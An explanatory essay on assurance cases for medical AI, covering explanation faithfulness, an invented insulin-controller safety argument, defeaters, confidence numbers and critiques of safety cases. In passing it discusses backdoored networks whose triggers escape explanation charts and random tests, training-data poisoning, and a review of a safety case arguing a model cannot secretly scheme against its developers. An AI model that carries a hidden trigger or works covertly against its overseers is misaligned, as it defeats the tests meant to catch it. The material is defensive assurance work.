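Explanations like Jia's random forest come from a second calculation that approximates the original model. Suppose such an approximation agrees with a dosing model on 98% of recommendations, and abrupt changes make up 1% of all recommendations. The approximation could be wrong about every abrupt change and still agree on 98% overall. An assessor would therefore need to know how well it matches the model in the hazardous cases.

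An explanation can mislead even when it closely matches the model. Ward and Habli describe three problems that other researchers have found with explanations of this kind: they do not capture cause and effect, very different explanations can fit the same model equally well, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.

Sepsis illustrates the second problem. The shock index is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, so it usually rises when blood pressure falls. One explanation might attribute a recommendation to blood pressure and another might attribute it to the index, even though both reproduce the model's advice. A developer who wanted a poor model accepted could present whichever explanation looked more reasonable. An honest developer might do the same by accident, by showing clinicians several charts and keeping the one they liked.

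Agreement with clinical expectations is therefore limited evidence. A network with a backdoor could rely on sensible inputs for almost every patient, and a chart averaged over data without the trigger would look normal.

One response is to use a model that people can understand directly, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. On the ventilator task, logistic regression was 82% accurate, compared with 86% for the neural network. Jia chose the network because it performed better, most clearly on AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from one group than to one from the other. The network's AUC was 0.94 and logistic regression's was 0.83.

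Jia's comparison of the network with five other models may have been unfair. Each of the five has an AUC within 0.01 of its recall, as would happen if the AUCs had been calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of the underlying scores. If so, the network's real advantage could be much smaller. Anyone using this result to justify an opaque model should first recalculate those AUCs from the scores.

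Simple models have limits too. Losing four percentage points of accuracy could matter to patients, and few clinicians could work through 25 related inputs at the bedside, even if they could see every weight. A transparent model would also respond to a false reading as if it were true.

Another response is to rely on tests of what the model does. Jia's team found the sepsis hazard by asking which dose changes would be dangerous, then counting them. This evidence would still be valid even if every explanation of the model were wrong. But a test covers only a problem that someone has thought of, and an explanation can suggest a new one. If a chart showed that a model depended heavily on a patient's admission type, a developer could change only that input and see whether the dose changed. The safety case could then cite the test result instead of the chart.

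### A faithful explanation of false data

An explanation can accurately describe a model's calculation and still support a dangerous dose. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 78 mmHg, but the model receives a value of 52. It recommends more vasopressor, and the explanation gives low blood pressure as the main reason. This is true of the calculation but not of the patient. The explanation may even make clinicians less likely to reject the advice, because raising the vasopressor dose would be reasonable if the value were correct.

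Jia's hazard analysis includes accidental causes of this problem, such as corrupted data, wrong units, and test results from another patient. An attacker could produce the same false input. Jia assigns these causes to the design of the user interface, which is sensible but leaves open what the interface should show.

Doctors may not check the inputs without prompting. In the simulated ward, they did not look at the monitor or the patient's chart more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The experiment altered only the recommendation and kept the patient information correct, so it provides no direct evidence about whether doctors would notice false data behind a plausible recommendation.

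A better display would show the condition of the data next to the reasons for the advice. This invented example uses the same patient:

| Main reasons for the advice | Value used | Source | Data check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | 52 mmHg | Hospital record, 40 minutes old | Bedside monitor shows 78 mmHg |
| Organ failure score | 9 | Calculated from the record | Uses the disputed blood pressure |
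| Lactate | 3.1 mmol/L | Laboratory, two hours old | Patient identity matches, no second test |

Here the explanation shows which inputs matter most and therefore which to check first. The second row matters because one false reading can affect several reasons at once. Without that row, a doctor might take the organ failure score as independent confirmation that the patient needs more vasopressor.

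The software should compare the values itself and withhold the recommendation if an important input fails the check, because a warning that depends on a busy doctor reading it is weaker protection. As with glucose sensors, the comparison needs an independent source, so the bedside monitor should keep showing its own reading on its own screen.

Some false inputs would pass these checks. If someone put the wrong patient's name on a blood sample, the laboratory's message would be authentic and the identity would appear to match. The hospital would need safeguards when staff take the sample. The safety team could test the whole arrangement by repeating the simulated-ward experiment with false patient data and measuring how often doctors noticed the false data with and without the data checks.

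For an insulin user, a similar display could accompany the phone alerts described earlier.

### A proposed framework for NHS safety documents

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes a way to include explanations in the documents that DCB0129 and its companion standard already require. Despite its title, the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework is a proposal by an independent researcher and not an NHS standard. It has five checkpoints:

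1. During hazard identification, the team examines which inputs the model depends on overall and records any worrying pattern in the hazard log.
2. During verification, it checks whether explanations of individual predictions fit clinical reasoning.
3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians try out the explanations and report whether they can use them.
4. Before release, the safety case links the findings to risks and to the measures that control them.
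5. After release, the manufacturer monitors whether the explanations change over time.

The framework has not been tested in a live deployment. Its worked example is a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. An analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The team records the hazard that the model might miss unusual cases of sepsis, then retrains the model. A second analysis shows a better balance and goes into the safety case as validation evidence.

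To show that the retrained model misses fewer unusual cases, the team would have to count missed cases before and after retraining. The example gives no such counts, and a better-balanced chart does not establish the improvement. Gigiu does say that explanations should support other evidence, including performance tests, and should not be conclusive on their own. The example would have been more convincing if it had included such tests alongside the chart.

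Gigiu also argues that AI needs this extra evidence because the same input can produce different outputs. That reason does not normally apply to a fixed network like Jia's ventilator model, where the difficulty is predicting how it will respond to untested inputs.

Monitoring explanations after release could be useful for security. If a glucose model suddenly began to depend much more on one input, the cause might be a changed sensor, a faulty update, poisoned data or an ordinary change in the patients using the device. An investigator would have to find out which.

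The proposal's main advantage is giving clinical safety officers a place to put explanations without creating another set of documents. But none of the checkpoints sets a minimum for how closely an explanation must match the model, or requires a check that the model's inputs were true. In a trial, two safety teams could assess the same model, one with the framework and one without, to compare the hazards they find and the time they take.

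## A combined argument for one controller, worked through

Tests of an insulin controller's network, records of its training data and a limit on the dose it can give each support only part of the claim that the controller is safe. The following example shows how they can fit together. The device, its assurance case and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

The device's sensor reports glucose every five minutes. A small neural network forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and a conventional algorithm uses the forecast to set the dose. A simple reactive controller, which does not use the network, calculates a second dose. A clamp like the one in GlucOS limits how far the first dose can exceed the second. The manufacturer retrains the network once a year, and it does not learn in between.

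### The top claim

The top claim is that the risk of a harmful overdose, whether from a fault or an attack, is acceptable when adults with type 1 diabetes use the device at home with its named sensor and pump. An overdose counts as harmful if insulin from the controller keeps true glucose below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes. Faults must cause fewer than one harmful overdose per 10,000 patient-days. The claim gives no rate for attacks because the device must prevent a harmful overdose even during an attack.

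No device could do that against every attacker, so the case has to state which ones it covers. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues grade attackers from A to E in *Security-Informed Safety: Integrating Security within the Safety Demonstration of a Smart Device*. At level A, an unskilled person runs programs that others wrote. At level D, an expert uses specialised tools, obtains equipment to practise on and influences knowledgeable insiders. Level E adds purpose-built equipment, large test beds and coordinated attacks.

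The invented case covers levels A to D and assumes that the attacker knows how every safeguard works. It excludes attackers with physical access to the pump. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, writing about industrial equipment, expect government agencies to advise on which attackers to plan for. A pump manufacturer might itself have to justify the choice.

### Causes of an overdose

| Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Shared safeguard | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
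|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads too high | An attacker raises the readings | A check that glucose responds to insulin as expected, plus fingerstick tests | Laboratory comparisons for faults, attempts by hired testers for attacks | A short error at night may go unnoticed |
| The network learned from too few low readings | Someone poisons its training data | Dose clamp | Proof about the clamp's code | The limit may be too high during exercise |
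| The controller loses its record of the dinner dose | An attacker deletes the record | The pump keeps a second record, and the controller doses only if the two agree | Tests that corrupt one record | One flaw could corrupt both |
| The wearer enters too high a background rate | Someone with the wearer's password raises it | The wearer confirms any increase on the pump | Usability trials and login tests | The wearer may confirm a wrong value |
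| The manufacturer releases a faulty update | An insider adds harmful code | A second team tests and signs each release | Release records and trials with altered updates | The tests may miss the problem |

A complete case would need a similar table for insulin underdose. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) also includes infection among the hazards of an example insulin pump.

### The argument as numbered goals

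1. The risk of a harmful overdose is acceptable for the stated patients, faults and attackers. Goals 2 to 8 support this claim.
2. The teams have identified every credible cause of an overdose. *Safety evidence:* hazard analysis. *Security evidence:* threat model.
3. Every device runs the software and model that the teams assessed. *Shared evidence:* release records, and tests in which the device rejects unsigned versions.
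4. Averaged over any hour, the readings that the controller uses are no more than 40 mg/dL too high. *Safety evidence:* laboratory comparisons and service records. *Security evidence:* attempts by hired testers to falsify readings.
5. The network forecasts low glucose accurately enough for the dose algorithm. *Safety evidence:* errors on low readings in each patient group. *Security evidence:* provenance records for the training data.
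6. Whatever the network forecasts, the controller gives at most 3 units more than the reactive controller would in any three hours. *Shared evidence:* a proof about the clamp's code. *Security evidence:* attempts to alter the clamp, its settings or the record of past doses.
7. Extra insulin within that limit does not cause a harmful overdose. *Shared evidence:* simulations of the most dangerous doses that the clamp permits.
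8. If a check fails, the device returns to a safe background dose and wakes the wearer. *Safety evidence:* trials with sleeping users. *Security evidence:* attempts to silence the alarm or trigger it repeatedly.

Charts that explain the network's forecasts might help its developers find faults, but none of these goals relies on them. The teams would link their safety and security evidence as in SSAF.

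Sharing evidence saves work but leaves both teams exposed if that evidence is compromised. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues argue that a security-informed case must consider whether someone has falsified or withheld findings. If one person could edit the simulation results for goal 7, both teams would lose their support for that goal at once.

More claims depend on the assumption that each device runs the assessed software than on any other assumption. Someone who could install a different version could remove the sensor checks, the clamp and the alarm, and replace the network. Goals 4, 5, 6 and 8 could then be false, and goal 7 would no longer matter because nothing would enforce the limit. A team could easily take this assumption for granted, so the example makes it a goal with its own evidence.

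False readings would do the next most damage, because they mislead the reactive controller as well as the network.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and a reviewer could find all of them in the draft argument.

- **Rebutting**, a reason the claim may be false. By the estimate used earlier for the clamp, 3 extra units could lower glucose by 50 mg/dL after two hours. A wearer who started at 100 mg/dL would fall to 50, so goal 7 is false as written.
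- **Undermining**, a reason the evidence may be unreliable. The laboratory comparisons for goal 4 used sensors from one production line. Abbott traced the fault behind its 2025 recall to one of several lines, so the tests might have missed it.
- **Undercutting**, a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the supporting claims are true. Readings can be too high at the same time as the network asks for extra insulin, but each team checked its limit on its own.

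The teams respond to the first defeater by halving the clamp's limit to 1.5 units, which keeps the fall to about 25 mg/dL at most. They also allow no extra insulin when the reading is below 110 mg/dL. They respond to the second defeater by testing sensors from every line.

The third takes more thought. If the sensor reads 110 mg/dL and is 40 too high, true glucose is 70. If the reading is correct but the network uses its whole allowance, glucose falls from 110 to 85. Both results are above 54 mg/dL, but together they give

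110 − 40 − 25 = 45 mg/dL

Each team had treated the same safety margin as its own. The teams therefore tighten the limit on sensor error to 25 mg/dL, which raises the result to 60 mg/dL. The tighter limit leaves little room for detecting attacks, because a sensor with a 12% average error is already wrong by about 13 mg/dL at that level. The sum also leaves out glucose that is already falling, so the simulations for goal 7 have to include it.

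Exercise is harder to deal with. If it doubles the effect of insulin, the extra dose could lower glucose by 50 mg/dL instead of 25, leaving it at 35. The wearer can announce exercise so that the device gives no extra insulin, but people may forget to do so.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires the team to answer each defeater, change the device or the argument, or consciously accept a residual doubt. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) allows a residual doubt only if the team has shown that its risk is negligible. Unannounced exercise is too common for its risk to be negligible, so the defeater stays open. The top claim lacks support until the team can show, for example, that the device detects the fall early enough to prevent harm.

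The team also needs a record that someone else can use later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and presents a standard form for this purpose. For the exercise problem, the form would record the affected goal, the reasoning, the trigger (exercise that the wearer has not announced), the status (open), the attempted remedy and the remaining risk. The researchers tried the form on a drone and a molecular program, but have not yet studied how other teams use it.

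Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records minor problems and leaves out serious ones. One existing measure of confidence only counts the resolved defeaters. For this device, a score of nine out of ten would look good even if the unresolved defeater were unannounced exercise.

### Putting a number on confidence

In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check the logic, then look for defeaters, and only then consider numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in each of its supporting claims. If the teams were 95% confident in each of goals 2 to 8, and the goals were independent, this would give

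0.95⁷ ≈ 70%

A more cautious version adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives 65%. With 20 claims at 95%, the first method would give 36% and the more cautious one zero. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either for general use, because the result falls at every level of an argument and mostly does not reflect how the claims support one another.

The network's accuracy and the dose clamp both protect against a bad forecast, so one can compensate for the other. Suppose the teams have a 10% doubt about the network's accuracy and a 1% doubt about the clamp. Multiplying their confidence in the two gives about an 11% doubt that both work. If the doubts were independent and either safeguard were enough, the chance that both failed would be only 0.1%. But altered software could disable both, so 0.1% is too low.

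The new method uses different calculations for claims that cover separate situations and for claims that provide overlapping protection. Its inputs are still personal judgements. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence could all produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method avoids the problems found in that review, but this is their own assessment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that practitioners using Assurance 2.0 must set their own thresholds for sufficient confidence.

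Many practitioners prefer to avoid such numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees most often gained confidence through review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, so the sample may not be typical.

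### What 1,000 safe runs can show

Some evidence does support a numerical claim. Suppose the safety team simulates 1,000 independent patient-days, with meals, exercise and sensor faults drawn at random as they would occur in use, and sees no harmful overdose. If the probability of one per run is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

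The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of harmful events is below about 0.3% per run. This upper bound is 30 times the limit of one in 10,000 in the top claim. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below that limit would take about 30,000 runs without a harmful event. Even then, the result would apply to real patients only as far as the simulator represents them.

The team must count every run. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts its failures. One harmful event in the 1,000 runs would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%. The team would have to start counting again if it fixed the controller after that event.

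The runs must also be independent. Suppose the team simulated 20 virtual patients for 50 days each, and whether an overdose occurred depended almost entirely on the patient. The evidence would then be closer to 20 runs than 1,000, and the upper bound would be about 14%.

None of this limits what an attacker can do. Random runs can easily miss a rare, dangerous sequence of false readings, just as they can miss a backdoor's trigger, but an attacker who found the sequence could use it every time. The probability of harm during an attack could be close to 100% even if every test had passed. Simulating 1,000 attacks would bound this probability only for attackers who choose their false readings the same way the testers do.

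It is tempting to solve this problem by estimating how often attacks happen:

probability of harm from attack = probability of attack × probability of harm if attacked

Suppose the team guesses that a wearer has a one-in-a-million chance of being attacked on any day. Even if every attack caused an overdose, the overdose risk would be far below the limit for faults, and the team could call the device safe without any defences. If someone then published a working attack and attacks became 1,000 times as common, the risk would rise to one in 1,000 patient-days, which is ten times the limit, without any change to the device.

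The invented case therefore addresses the harm an attack would cause if it occurred. The estimate that glucose would fall no lower than 60 mg/dL, leaving exercise aside, does not depend on how often attacks occur, though guesses about frequency can help a manufacturer decide which vulnerability to fix first. The estimate holds only if no attacker in the threat model can exceed the limits on sensor error and extra insulin, and the security team has to support that with its own tests.

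### Two changes after release

Suppose researchers disclose that anyone within radio range can write false readings to the sensor's memory. The sensor then sends them with valid proof of origin. Separately, the manufacturer retrains the network on another year of data. The two changes reopen different goals:

| Goal | Sensor vulnerability | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acceptable risk | Reopens | Reopens, because the 1,000 runs tested the old network |
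| 2. All causes identified | Reopens, because the teams missed a cause | Reopens if the network has new inputs |
| 3. Assessed software | Reopens when the manufacturer issues a patch | Reopens, because the teams must assess and sign the new version |
| 4. Accurate readings | Reopens for attacks | Reopens if a sensor check uses the network's forecasts |
| 5. Accurate forecasts | Reopens if training data came from affected sensors | Reopens |
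| 6. Limited extra insulin | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| 7. No harm within the limit | Reopens, because it assumes a limited sensor error | Stays closed |
| 8. Safe fallback | Reopens if false readings can avoid triggering it | Stays closed |

The clamp's limit still holds after both changes, although it protects the wearer less after the disclosure. Until a patch is ready, the manufacturer could restrict the device to the usual background dose overnight. That would limit overdoses but leave some wearers with higher glucose, so the safety team would also have to reopen the argument about underdose.

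A team could easily miss how retraining the network affects the sensor checks. If the device rejects readings that differ too much from the network's forecast, a new network changes which false readings the device accepts. The hired testers would then have to repeat their attacks, even though the sensor and its software had not changed.

A manufacturer that buys its network may not know when the supplier changes it. Lee and colleagues describe this problem for AI systems whose suppliers update models without notice, so the owner cannot keep the assessed version fixed. Goal 3 helps because the device rejects any version the teams have not signed.

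Claims can also weaken even when nobody changes the device, because attackers improve. If someone released a simple program for the sensor attack, a person at level A could do what previously required an expert. The teams should therefore review the threat model on a schedule as well as after disclosures.

Updating also depends on people being able to find the evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) found that companies mostly handled security evidence within individual teams, without a company-wide framework. If the sensor team kept its test results to itself, the safety team might not learn that goal 4 had lost its support.

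### Do assurance cases make devices safer?

Critics argue that assurance cases can encourage confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Someone who sets out to write such an argument may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Hawkins reports that critics also commonly fault teams for writing the case after they have finished the design and for treating it as paperwork.

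Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the accident as evidence against safety cases, which it links to a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins draws the opposite lesson from Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss. The accident shows that a bad case can give false reassurance. But a careful hazard analysis might also have found the danger, so the accident doesn't show that a safety case was needed to find it.

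The main reply to the charge of confirmation bias is to make people look for faults in the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence. Under Hawkins's method, the team looks for challenges to each level of the argument before writing the next, and later sends the case for independent review. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the device is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that this team needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

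There is some evidence that such challenges find real problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers used countercases to examine an AI developer's argument that its model could not secretly work against its users or developers. They found that the top claim was underspecified and that the evidence did not sufficiently support key parts of the argument. They also noted that the tests covered behaviour in particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. The argument for an insulin network has the same gap if the network passes its tests but might still contain a backdoor. A single review does not show how often countercases succeed. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible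 to keep confirmation bias out.

We still don't know whether assurance cases reduce harm. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of assurance cases poor, although all three work on them. The main review of whether assurance cases are effective relied on published literature and interviews. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but people who have spent years on a method may overestimate its benefits.

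Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that weak evidence does not show that safety cases fail, and that most other safety activities are equally untested. They would compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed, compulsory standards. Their reply is fair, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to prefer an assurance case to those alternatives. In the invented case, writing the two limits into one argument helped a reviewer notice that both teams relied on the same safety margin. A joint hazard review might have caught that mistake with less paperwork.
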